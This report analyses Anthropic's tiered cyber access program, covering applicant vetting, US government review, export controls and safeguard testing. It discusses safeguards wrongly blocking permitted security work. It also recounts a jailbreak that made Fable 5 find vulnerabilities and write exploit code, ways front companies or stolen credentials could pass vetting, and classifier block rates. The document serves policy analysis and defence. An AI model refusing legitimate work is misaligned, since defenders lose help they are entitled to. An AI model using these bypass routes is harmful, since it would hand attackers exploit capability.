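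### Accounts and seats

Only organizations with a Claude Enterprise or Console (API) account can apply. Each can give access to up to 75 members of the testing team it named in its application. If new members join that team, the organization can add them without applying again.

In Console, every administrator counts toward the limit of 75, even one who never tests anything. An organization that exceeds the limit loses the program's access in all its workspaces until its count is back to 75 or fewer. A large firm could therefore cut off its testers mid-job by appointing one administrator too many.

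Anthropic says the tier is for penetration testing firms and in-house red teams whose core work is offensive. It admitted such companies to the program before it introduced the tiers. Ridge Security (2026) says it was verified in May, and Escape, which builds offensive security tools, has also announced its admission. Both cases predate the current requirements, so they don't show how strictly Anthropic applies them. On October 24, Anthropic asked applicants to give identifying details, describe their work and attest to security controls. By December 2, it had added separate evidence requirements for four kinds of Red Team applicant.

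### In-house red teams

A company with its own red team, such as a bank, first has to prove that it runs a security program. Anthropic accepts any of these:

- The cybersecurity section of its latest annual report. Companies write these sections themselves, so they mostly show what a company says it does.
- A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and an outside auditor checks that the company identifies its risks and has a system for dealing with them. A certificate may cover only one office or product, so a reviewer has to read its scope.
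- A SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accounting firm examines whether the company's security controls worked over a period of months. (A Type I report covers a single date.) The report can describe failures, so having one doesn't mean that every control worked.
- A paid bug bounty program that has run for at least 12 months. This shows that the company has kept paying to learn about its own flaws.

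Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation that applies to their sector. They also need to show that they are listed in a sector registry.

These documents show how well a company protects itself, which matters because intruders will find it harder to steal an approved account from a company with good security. But ISO auditors don't assess whether the company's red team would attack a competitor.

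The company must also give the team's name, lead and approximate headcount, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorizes each test in advance. It must send a redacted internal test report, public evidence such as research or conference talks, or proof that team members hold offensive security certifications.

The best known of these certifications is probably the OSCP. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into machines on a practice network, and then have to write a report on how they did it. The exam is hard to pass without real skill, but a skilled criminal could pass it too. Anthropic also names GPEN and CREST Registered Tester, two other certifications for penetration testers.

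The confirmation about authorization bears most directly on misuse. It is also the item that rests entirely on the company's word.

### Established testing firms

A security firm needs only one of the four listed proofs, and it must be in the firm's own name. Some take much more work to get than others.

CREST is a nonprofit membership body that accredits security testing companies. It has over 500 member companies, according to its *About Membership*. CREST checks a company's operating procedures, the security and development of its staff, its approach to testing and its data security. Companies submit their policies for assessment, sign a code of conduct and go through a lighter check each year, according to CREST. The standard for penetration testing now has an annex on testing with AI. However, CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards* doesn't require individual testers to hold a CREST qualification,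 since assessors can also consider their skills and experience. Accreditation is therefore better evidence of a firm's procedures than of an individual tester's ability. Anthropic also accepts CHECK, a British government scheme for penetration testing firms, and FedRAMP 3PAO status, which lets a firm assess cloud services for US federal agencies.

**Full membership in FIRST**, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, is unusually good evidence that a company exists and has real staff. Monash University's *FIRST Membership* lists over 695 members in 105 countries. Under the process described in *FIRST Site Visit Requirements and Assessment* (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, 2020), an existing member sponsors the candidate, visits its premises and checks how it stores, shares and destroys confidential information. The other members can then object. But the sponsor's job is "not to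 investigate or judge", and the document warns that a visit won't make a team trusted. FIRST assesses teams that respond to attacks, so membership shows little about how a firm behaves when it carries out attacks.

**CVE Numbering Authorities** assign the identification numbers in the CVE catalog. According to the US standards agency NIST, they are usually software vendors or other seasoned organizations with a record of vulnerability research. NIST calls the requirements for becoming one nominal, with no fee or contract. On the oss-sec mailing list, a contributor who signs as Art wrote that in practice a somewhat informal project can become one. A listing shows that a firm handles reports of flaws, which calls for some discretion, but not that anyone has ever hired the firm to test a system.

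**A recent CVE credit.** This is the weakest of the four. A credit means the firm found at least one real flaw and is listed in the catalog as the finder. The flaw can be minor, since Anthropic sets no minimum severity, and the product can be obscure. Anthropic also doesn't define "recent". AI has probably made credits easier to earn. Todd cites a VulnCheck report on the first half of 2026 that covered 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered by AI.

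### Smaller firms and government teams

A smaller testing firm that has none of those proofs can still apply, but it has to provide all of the following:

- proof that it registered as a business a year ago or earlier
- a public description of the tests it sells
- two or more testers who hold certifications in offensive security
- a client reference, or a redacted test report or statement of work, from the past year

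The last item is the only one in either list for testing firms that comes from paid client work. A statement of work describes what a client has hired the firm to do, so it is also decent evidence that the client agreed to the test.

Government red teams have almost the same requirements as in-house teams. They must name the team and its lead, confirm that someone authorizes each test in advance, and show certifications, public work or a redacted report. Unlike a company, they don't have to prove that they run a security program. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but it may assume that a government body is easy to identify and already has someone overseeing it.

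Governments don't always keep their offensive tools safe, though. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. About a month later, the WannaCry ransomware, which used one of those tools, disrupted hospitals across England. A government team must attest to the same account security controls as everyone else in the tier, but a bank must also send a document to support its claim to be well run.

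### Illustration: a firm with four testers

A hypothetical three-year-old firm has four testers and checks the websites and office networks of local businesses. It has no accreditation, FIRST membership, CVE listing or CVE credit, so it has to meet every condition for smaller firms.

The firm's entry in the public company register proves its age, and its website is enough to show which services it offers. If two of its testers hold the OSCP, the firm should send links to pages where the issuer confirms their certificates, under the same names as in the application. If only one tester were certified, a second would have to pass an exam first, however experienced the others are.

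Recent work is harder to prove. A test report describes a client's weaknesses, so the firm needs the client's consent to share it and has to redact much of it. But a report without the client's name is almost impossible to verify, and Anthropic prefers evidence that its reviewers can check independently. A reference from a client who agrees to take a call would probably be more convincing.

The firm also has to attest to the tier's security controls. If its testers work on their own laptops, it will have to replace those laptops with devices it controls. It also needs background checks on all four testers.

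Anthropic states that matching one of its descriptions doesn't guarantee approval. For instance, Anthropic could doubt the reference or decide that the firm does too much work for the police. The firm can use Defense Access during the review, which may well take more than two weeks. If Anthropic approves the firm, its testers can build exploits and attack the firm's own systems, but they need a separate approval to use this access for client work, which is the firm's entire business.

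A CVE record can replace all four items if it credits the firm for a flaw that one of its testers found in a published product. A credit in the tester's own name wouldn't count.

### Credentials as a guide to conduct

Anthropic's requirements are based on the assumption that organizations with recognized credentials and a record of offensive work will use Claude properly. This is fairly reasonable, because a testing firm depends on its reputation and would quickly lose clients if one of its people broke into a system without permission. Past jobs are also evidence of conduct, because a client has already let the firm into its systems and is willing to vouch for it.

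Most of the accepted proofs are little help against a professional who decides to break the law. An OSCP certificate shows that its holder can break into machines, a skill that makes a dishonest holder more dangerous. An ISO certificate shows that a company manages its own risks. In December 2025, two Americans who had worked in the cybersecurity industry, one of them as an incident response manager, pleaded guilty in a US court to a ransomware conspiracy. Their work histories would probably have counted in their favor on an application like this one.

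A team's evidence of its work also covers only some of the people who will use the model. An in-house team of 75 can meet the evidence requirement with one redacted report that perhaps three of its members wrote. Anthropic requires background checks on the rest but leaves them to the employer.

Checking credentials is therefore better at keeping out strangers and amateurs than at detecting a dishonest expert. Anthropic also retains data from approved accounts to look for misuse. Its help page gives no evidence that certified testers misuse their access less often than others, and Anthropic may not have any yet.

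### Small firms and front companies

Suppose the firm with four testers is in Nairobi. Accreditation would spare it the longer list of evidence, but the firm would have to pay for it. In March 2026, CREST charged £7,500 a year for regional membership and £26,500 for global membership. It now has new membership tiers, so these prices may have changed. CREST halves its fees for firms with an annual income under £5 million in countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. The Nairobi firm would qualify, but a similar firm in Brazil would pay the full price. Firms also need to prepare for the formal assessment. CREST offers a pathway that shows them what to improve beforehand, and it reports that firms that complete the pathway succeed more often.

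A well-funded, well-prepared firm may still be refused access, because in October Anthropic was also weighing the laws of an applicant's country. A refusal would also hurt the firm's clients, such as a hospital in Nairobi that faces attackers from all over the world and would have to rely on testers with weaker tools or pay for a foreign firm.

Approving the wrong firm could do more damage. In 2018, US prosecutors said that the criminal group FIN7 had used a front company called Combi Security, which advertised penetration testing, to look legitimate and recruit hackers. Its website listed some of the group's victims as clients. A similar company today could register, wait a year, put up a page about its services, hire two certified testers who believe the work is legal, and forge a redacted report. Once it was approved, the classifiers would do little to stop it. They blocked none of the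 50 attempts at multi-stage attacks when Anthropic tested this tier.

This danger justifies asking small firms for more than a website. But the extra paperwork falls mainly on honest firms without a CVE credit. A front company with one good hacker could find a flaw, report it, and use the resulting credit in place of the paperwork. It would still go through the ordinary business check, but it could pass with a genuine registration.

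Anthropic could narrow this gap by asking every testing firm for a recent client that its reviewers can contact. An honest firm, in Nairobi or elsewhere, could usually arrange that with a phone call. A front company would have to invent a client who could convince the reviewers, which is possible but riskier than forging a report. Anthropic could then stop requiring two certified testers when clients confirm that a firm's work was authorized and competent.

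## Specialized Access: testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfers with US government review

Specialized Access is the least restricted tier of the Cyber Verification Program. It is for teams that have permission to attack systems that many people depend on. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic gave flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfer infrastructure (the systems banks use to pay each other) as examples. Anthropic reviews each new applicant together with the US government.

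### What the tier is for

Suppose a grid operator wants to know whether an intruder with an engineer's stolen password could open the circuit breakers in its substations. Its red team would probably run most of the test on a copy of the control system, since a clumsy probe of live equipment could cause a power cut. The work takes much the same skills as testing a hospital's patient portal, but if a working exploit leaked from this team, someone could use it to black out a city.

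The tier also covers research into what Anthropic calls "the highest-severity techniques", but the help page doesn't define the phrase or give examples. A team studying how malware spreads between control systems, for instance, can't tell from the page whether it needs this tier or Red Team Access.

Each organization can have up to 25 approved users. Console administrators count toward the limit, as they do in Red Team Access. Unlike the lower tiers, Specialized Access isn't available through other companies' apps built on Claude.

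Anthropic advises organizations to give this access only to the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and to keep everyone else on a lower tier. It doesn't explain the number 25, but a small group leaves fewer accounts for an intruder to steal, which matters more at this tier than at any other.

### What a new applicant has to show

Specialized Access is meant for organizations that focus specifically on red teaming systemically important infrastructure, so running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify. A power company that investigates intrusions belongs in Defense Access. If it also has a red team that attacks its office network, that team probably belongs in Red Team Access.

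An applicant for Specialized Access has to prove that it is authorized to test these systems. Anthropic lists acceptable documents for Red Team Access but not for Specialized Access. A grid operator's own team could presumably send a letter from the executive responsible for the control systems. A bank would find this harder, because an interbank transfer system usually has a separate operator. The bank can authorize testing of its own connection, but it would need the operator's permission to test the central system.

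The applicant must also describe the activities that it can't carry out under Red Team Access. The easiest way to identify them is probably to work in that tier first and record what Claude blocks. That record may include permitted activities, since Anthropic warns that its safeguards still block some of them by mistake.

Anthropic sets no target time for Specialized Access because of the joint review, so the wait could be long. An organization that applies right away may get Red Team Access while it waits, but it can't edit its application, so anything it learns in the meantime may come too late to include. A team without much experience of Claude's limits would therefore do better to apply for Red Team Access first.

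### The restriction of June 2026

The US government had already decided once which organizations could use a Mythos model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the government put both models under export controls, which required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

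According to Anthropic, the government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* also attributed the government's action to concern about Chinese access to Mythos and a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

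Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, even Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts were designed to support defensive work.

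Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter that called on the Trump administration to reverse the restriction. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that AI companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on, while Chinese developers and state-backed hackers kept theirs.

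If Anthropic's tests were right, the critics had a strong case, because the order took away a defensive tool without denying attackers anything new. But *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) described a government fear that went beyond this one jailbreak: that users could get around the models' guardrails. Officials had little time to find out whether a worse jailbreak existed, and Anthropic said that no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

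The government relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* that more than 100 American companies and institutions were to regain access, and that the administration had not publicly explained how it was choosing them.

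On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic had agreed in exchange to tell the government about any malicious use it detected, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to work on standards for later models.

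Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier, which helped end the dispute, would flag more harmless requests from programmers doing ordinary coding and debugging.

### The government's part in the review

Anthropic was cooperating with the government on access before this dispute, and it doesn't say that the dispute led to the joint reviews. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published three days before the order, Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 through Glasswing "in collaboration with the US government". In August, it said it was still expanding Glasswing with its government partners, focusing on organizations that protect critically important infrastructure.

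Anthropic says on its help pages that it examines every application in depth in collaboration with the US government. At launch, Reuters reported in Claims Journal that the two vet each member together. Neither Anthropic nor Reuters named the agency that takes part, described what it examines or said whether it can refuse an applicant. Anthropic also doesn't say whether officials see the whole application, which could describe how the applicant plans to attack a power grid.

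Several agencies could be the one that reviews applicants. In its June 30 post, Anthropic listed the parts of government it had worked with on a recent executive order about AI security, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. Anthropic also mentioned national security agencies without naming them. Commerce is a reasonable guess because its secretary signed the June letter, but Anthropic didn't say that any of these bodies reviews applicants.

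A government veto has no obvious legal basis. Commerce dropped its license requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 30. The executive order President Trump signed on June 2 explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or approval process for AI models, according to the Australian publication IDM. But the government may not need a formal veto, because Anthropic could turn down anyone an agency objects to, and after June it has good reason to avoid another confrontation. A refused applicant might never learn whether the objection came from Anthropic or the government.

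There is a good security case for involving the government. An intelligence or law enforcement agency may know that a testing firm's owner is under investigation, or that the firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic couldn't learn this from a business registration or a test report. Officials can also ask a regulator whether an applicant has permission to test the grid. Because the public would suffer from a blackout, a public authority has a better claim than a private company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

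That last argument would be stronger if the public knew who was deciding. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded from the June events that US approval of the most advanced models lacked a set process. Anthropic wrote at the time that government involvement in AI releases "requires a durable, transparent process". The same standard seems fair for deciding who may use the models, and the reviews for Specialized Access don't yet meet it.

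### The transfer of Glasswing members

On October 24, Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's members would move into Specialized Access and needed no new approval for current models, which at the time were Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic had chosen these members because of the damage an attack on their code could do, and it didn't require them to have a red team. A company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals could have joined in June on that basis. If it applied now to look for flaws in its own code, it would probably get Defense Access, while a competitor that had joined Glasswing would have the least restricted tier.

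Some members clearly do the kind of work the tier is meant for. GovConWire, which covers US government contracting, cited a US official who said that the National Security Agency had used Mythos for authorized red-team tests of internal networks. The agency had its access through Glasswing. (Parts of it lost Mythos 5 in June under the government's own order.)

Anthropic doesn't say why it moved every member, but one practical reason is that they already had Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted, and a lower tier might have blocked work they had started. Many had also been through some scrutiny, since the government had cleared more than 100 American organizations in June. It is unknown whether that clearance was as thorough as the current reviews. The drawback is that some companies now have more offensive capability than their work requires.

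The words "current models" suggested that members might need new approval for later ones. The program has since added Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's December 2 page doesn't mention Glasswing, so members can't tell from it whether the exemption covers the new model or whether the 25-user limit applies to them.

### Organizations outside the United States

According to IDM, the Financial Times named 14 of the countries that members of Glasswing's second group came from, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Anthropic declined to confirm the list. According to SiliconANGLE, the newspaper also reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Anthropic announced no exception for foreign members, so they presumably moved into Specialized Access with the rest in October.

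These organizations had the least protection in June. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA lost its access, while the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept theirs to the older Mythos Preview. The partial approval of June 26 restored Mythos 5 only to US organizations. When the controls ended four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its international Glasswing partners.

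On October 24, Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to work with the US government to make more organizations eligible "both in the US and internationally", which suggests that eligibility abroad depended at least partly on the US government. Anthropic had removed that sentence by December 2. On the newer page, it neither bars foreign applicants nor says they are welcome, so a Japanese grid operator could prepare a full application without knowing whether it has any chance. The operator has a clearer route to Red Team Access, because Anthropic doesn't mention a government review for that tier and accepts at least one foreign government's accreditation, the British CHECK scheme.

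European and Asian governments, banks and utilities appear to have said little in public about the new tier. Some may not want to reveal that they have access, and others may not want to offend the people who decide whether they get it.

Allied operators have reason to worry. An operator that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted version of Claude needs a review that involves a foreign government, which could delay the application or object to it for reasons unrelated to security. If officials see the whole application, the operator may also have to tell them which of its systems it considers weak. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick described the June talks as an effort to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. An ally doesn't get to decide when those interests match its own, though they often do.

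Allies could also lose access because of a dispute that doesn't involve them. In March, the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks about military use of its models broke down. Switching to another American supplier might not help much, since in June the administration also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the US government, and OpenAI did so.

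However, the security case for US involvement extends to organizations outside the United States. Power companies in many countries buy control equipment from the same manufacturers, so an exploit that a team in Europe writes for its own grid might also work in Texas. US agencies may also know about a foreign firm's links to a hostile state when Anthropic doesn't.

Most of the dependence would remain without the joint review, because Anthropic is an American company and the June order applied to whole models, including one that any customer could use. A hospital in Lyon with Defense Access would be just as exposed to another such order as a bank in Frankfurt with Specialized Access. The review adds a separate decision about each organization, made partly by officials whom the applicant can't identify.

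Anthropic could reduce that added dependence by giving allied governments a role. German authorities are better placed than any US agency to know who has permission to test the German grid, and they could confirm that permission for a German applicant. US officials could then focus on whether the applicant is likely to pass the capability to someone else. Anthropic hasn't announced such an arrangement, and the US government is the only government named as a review partner on its December page.

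## What each tier still blocks, and how Anthropic tested it

Some activity stays off limits however much vetting a team has passed. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic's help page listed six prohibitions that apply in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until its users can't reach it
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
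- any request with stated malicious intent

Anthropic gives these as examples, so the full list may be longer. The program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a power grid tester with Specialized Access who asks about dangerous biology faces the same blocks as anyone else.

Most of the six would rarely affect honest testers, since hospitals don't hire red teams to wipe their backups. Denial of service is different, because some organizations pay testers to check whether a website can withstand a flood of traffic. The help page lists no exception for tests the owner has approved, so those testers probably need another tool.

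The ban on physical damage could interfere with legitimate testing under Specialized Access. A team that tests a power grid wants to know whether an intruder could damage equipment. Anthropic doesn't say on the page whether Claude may help write an exploit capable of such damage if the team runs it only on a copy of the control system. Anthropic presumably allows this, since the tier would otherwise be of little use to grid operators.

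The ban on stated malicious intent catches only people who announce what they are up to.

The original program also listed ransomware and bulk data copying as examples of work that no approval could unlock, but the December list names neither. The ban on extortion presumably still covers ransomware attacks, but it is unclear whether approval can now unlock bulk copying. A red team whose goal is to copy a hospital's patient records should ask Anthropic before planning the exercise around Claude.

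### Rules and filters

A classifier may or may not enforce a help page's prohibition in real time. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains the difference between a rule and its enforcement using Anthropic's Usage Policy, which applies to all Claude users, in the version that took effect on November 12. The policy allows security research on systems that the user owns or operates, but a filter can't determine who owns a system. The policy also makes clear that a real-time block is not in itself a violation.

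As a result, the filter sometimes stops work that the policy allows. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. Claude fixed a flaw with one line of code, and then the safeguards stopped the session. He knew about the Cyber Verification Program but objected to its waiting time, data retention, identity check, and the chance that Anthropic would refuse him permission to protect his own service. According to Cornelißen, he finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and his post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

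This is one person's account, and he doesn't say which Claude model he used. But in October Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code as work open to every user, so this was probably a false positive.

An approved red teamer could use Claude against a competitor's server without permission. The policy forbids this, but the request may look exactly like an authorized test. In that case, Anthropic has to rely on the program's terms and its monitoring of approved accounts.

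At launch, Todd reported that Red Team Access still blocked actions in real time if they could cause physical harm or mass disruption. He said only that Specialized Access had the fewest blocks, and the help page doesn't specify which of the six prohibitions a classifier enforces at that tier.

*Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) reports that by September, requests that a classifier flagged on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could go to the older Opus 4.8, as they had on Fable 5. If users turn off this automatic switch, the conversation pauses instead.

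Van de Meer, a security researcher, got the switch in a session where he wasn't planning any offensive work. He had also run into it several times while tracing a crash on the FreeBSD operating system. Citing another Anthropic help page, he suggests this happens because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can set them off. He still supports the safeguards and wrote that he would have worried more if Anthropic had none.

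### The CyScenarioBench test

Anthropic published a test of the tiers when it launched them in October. It used CyScenarioBench, a benchmark built by the AI security company Irregular that measures how well a model can carry out an attack with many stages. Antipov (2026), in *Anthropic открыла три уровня доступа к сильнейшим кибервозможностям Claude*, identifies the model as Claude Opus 5.5 and puts the number of scenarios at ten. He and Todd give the same results:

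| Version of the model | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Generally available | All, at the first prompt | None |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | Not reported |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized Access | Not reported | Not reported |

*CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from Irregular, describes how the company builds the scenarios. Irregular studies a real incident, works out which decisions the attacker faced, and sets up a new simulated organization with similar weaknesses. The organization has security monitoring that reacts to the intruder and simulated employees, some more careful than others. The model has to choose between routes, keep track of what it has already done, and recover from its own mistakes, and it can fail at this even if it is good at each separate task.

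Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't learn the answers in training, but this also prevents outsiders from checking what the ten scenarios contained. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces a real network and its defenders, and that its own tools for measuring how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

Irregular designed the benchmark to measure models' abilities, particularly whether a model could guide someone with little skill through a whole attack. Anthropic used it to measure how often its safeguards intervene.

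The results are fairly imprecise because there were only 50 trials. Defense Access blocked 92% of them, with a 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) of roughly 81% to 97%. Red Team Access completed 68%, with an interval of roughly 54% to 79%. It blocked none, but its true blocking rate could be as high as about 7%.

These intervals assume the trials were independent, which they may not have been. With 50 trials and ten scenarios, each scenario was presumably attempted five times, and repeated attempts at the same scenario probably tend to end the same way. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be larger.

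Even so, the difference between 46 blocks and none is far too large to be due to chance. The tiers differ sharply in practice, at least for attacks of this kind.

Todd adds that the success rate under Red Team Access matched that of the model with no safeguards. The model's own limits therefore probably caused the 16 failures, and an approved red team seems to get the full ability of Opus 5.5 for this work.

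### The four trials that Defense Access let through

Neither Todd nor Antipov reports how the four unblocked trials ended, and an unblocked attack can still fail. If these four were as likely to succeed as trials under Red Team Access, about three of them probably succeeded, and there is only a 1% chance that all four failed.

They may well have been atypical. Perhaps the model got stuck early and never did anything alarming enough to trigger the safeguards, in which case it may not have completed any attacks. Under Defense Access, the model may have completed attacks in anywhere from zero to 8% of the trials.

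It also matters which scenarios the four attempts came from. If they all came from the same one, Defense Access has a consistent gap for one type of attack, and anyone who discovers it can use it repeatedly. If they came from four different scenarios, the gaps are closer to random, and an attacker could keep trying until something worked. At 8% per attempt, at least one of nine independent attempts would more likely than not get through, though the blocked attempts would give Anthropic more chances to detect the attacker through its monitoring.

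Anthropic also hasn't published when in each trial the 46 blocks occurred. The generally available model never got past the first prompt, but if the safeguards stop a Defense Access user only at the last step, that user may already have most of what an attacker wants. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing how far each trial got.

### What the test didn't measure

Red Team Access is supposed to keep blocking the deployment of ransomware and damage to physical systems, yet it blocked nothing in 50 trials. The scenarios probably included no such actions, though the safeguards may have missed them. Either way, the test provides no evidence that the remaining blocks work. Such evidence would be useful because Claude Code wrote ransomware for Helton under the original program.

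The published results don't cover Specialized Access. This benchmark could hardly have distinguished it from Red Team Access anyway, because Red Team Access already blocked none of the trials. To show the difference, Anthropic would need scenarios that Red Team Access does block.

Members also get models other than Opus 5.5. Antipov mentions no results for the Mythos models, and Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the program after the test. A classifier that works well on one model may miss more on another that does the same task differently.

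Neither description mentions any attempt to disguise the attacks as harmless work, which a determined intruder with a stolen account would probably try. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June with carefully written prompts, so the 92% figure may be too optimistic when an attacker puts in some effort.

The test provides very little evidence about misuse by approved users. It shows how the safeguards respond to an attack, and they respond the same way whether or not the attacker has permission. A dishonest member of an approved red team would probably get the result in the table, with no blocks and about two successes in three.

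### Wrongful blocks on approved users

Every CyScenarioBench scenario is an attack, so a filter that blocked every request would have scored 50 out of 50, beating Defense Access. It would also have been useless to the hospital's incident response team. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli argue in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (2026) that a model also fails a safety test when it refuses a legitimate request, since most people who ask for security help are defenders. They work for Scale AI, which tests AI models commercially, but their point still holds.

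Anthropic says on its December help page that members of every tier should expect some refusals and blocks on permitted security work while it refines the safeguards. It also wrote on October 6 that it was still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding, which needs no approval.

The help page gives no block rate for any tier. The closest figure is from June, when Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the older model. That figure covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about security. It could be far off in either direction for a malware analyst, whose requests look more suspicious but whose filters are looser.

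Even a low rate of false flags can be a nuisance in long jobs. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 1% of the steps Claude takes while analyzing a malicious program, and the errors were independent, a 50-step job would have about a 40% chance of at least one interruption. That is much worse for a hospital with an intruder in its network than for a programmer doing routine work, who can tolerate the delay.

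Anthropic advises approved users who still run into blocks to check, once an administrator has confirmed their access, that they are in the right workspace and that their tier covers the work. The page offers no further steps. The notice that van de Meer received in Claude Code included a command for sending feedback, which may improve the classifier later but doesn't unblock the current task.

A team could keep an open-weight model ready for such cases, as Cornelißen recommends, but criminals can use the same models. When Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model gave a harmful answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. This partly supports techtipsy's complaint that the blocks mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules, but attackers who want the strongest models still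 have to get past the safeguards.

Anthropic could measure wrongful blocks with a test much like the one it has already run. For each tier, it would run a set of permitted tasks, such as analyzing known malware or confirming published flaws, and report how many the safeguards blocked. Attackers would learn very little from the results, and a hospital could find out in advance how often Claude is likely to stop working during an emergency.

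## Account security and monitoring of approved users

Vetting does not protect against someone who steals an approved user's login. Suppose a penetration tester follows an emailed link to a fake Claude login page and types in her password. The thief who built the page can now log in as her. If her firm has Red Team Access, the thief will get Claude's help writing working exploits without having shown a passport or a client reference.

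Thefts like this already happen. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 1, 2026) says that some of the misuse the company had seen in recent months involved credentials stolen from business customers. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* describes criminals who create, test and resell compromised accounts. Yubico sells security keys, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but an approved account would presumably sell for more than an ordinary one.

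### Controls by tier

On December 2, Anthropic asked organizations to attest to these controls:

| Control | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Any kind; phishing-resistant from December 15 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; not allowed from December 15 | Conflicting instructions: replaced every seven days, or turned off | Same conflict |
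| Accounts on the company's email domain | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Devices the organization controls | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Outbound network controls | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Background checks | Not listed | Required | Required |
| Single sign-on | Not listed | Not listed | Required |
| Managed devices with malware protection | Not listed | Not listed | Required |

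With multi-factor authentication, a password alone isn't enough to log in. The second factor is often a six-digit code, but the tester could type that into the fake page too, and the thief could enter it on the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant methods prevent this because they work only with the genuine site's address. These include passkeys, which are stored on a phone or computer, and physical security keys. OpenAI's own cyber program requires its *Advanced Account Security* setting, which relies on passkeys or physical keys and turns off password login.

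A secure login doesn't help if malware on a tester's laptop takes over her session after she has logged in, so there is good reason to require devices that the organization controls and, for Specialized Access, malware protection. Company-domain accounts make it easier for a firm to shut out a tester who leaves. With single sign-on, staff log in to everything through one company system, so the firm can cut her off everywhere at once. Outbound network controls limit the outside servers a computer can contact, making it harder to smuggle out a finished exploit. Background checks mainly protect against the approved users themselves.

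On October 24, Anthropic wrote that existing members keep their old security requirements for the access they already had.

### Seven-day keys and the December 15 change

Software can't tap a security key, so it usually sends an API key with each request. Anyone who copies the API key can use it from another computer. Programmers sometimes leak API keys by accident, for example by publishing code that contains one.

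Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average, long enough to do a lot of damage. From December 15, the tier requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows static or long-lived keys. Elsewhere on the December page, Anthropic says more simply that the tier won't allow API keys after that date.

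The change's effect on small teams depends on how they use Claude. The water utility's technician, who types her questions into an app, needs a passkey or a security key but has no API key to replace. A hospital whose software sends suspicious files to Claude overnight has to change how that software logs in. Anthropic addresses its instructions on controls to organizations, but the December 15 rule applies to the whole tier, so it presumably also covers individuals such as the bug bounty hunter.

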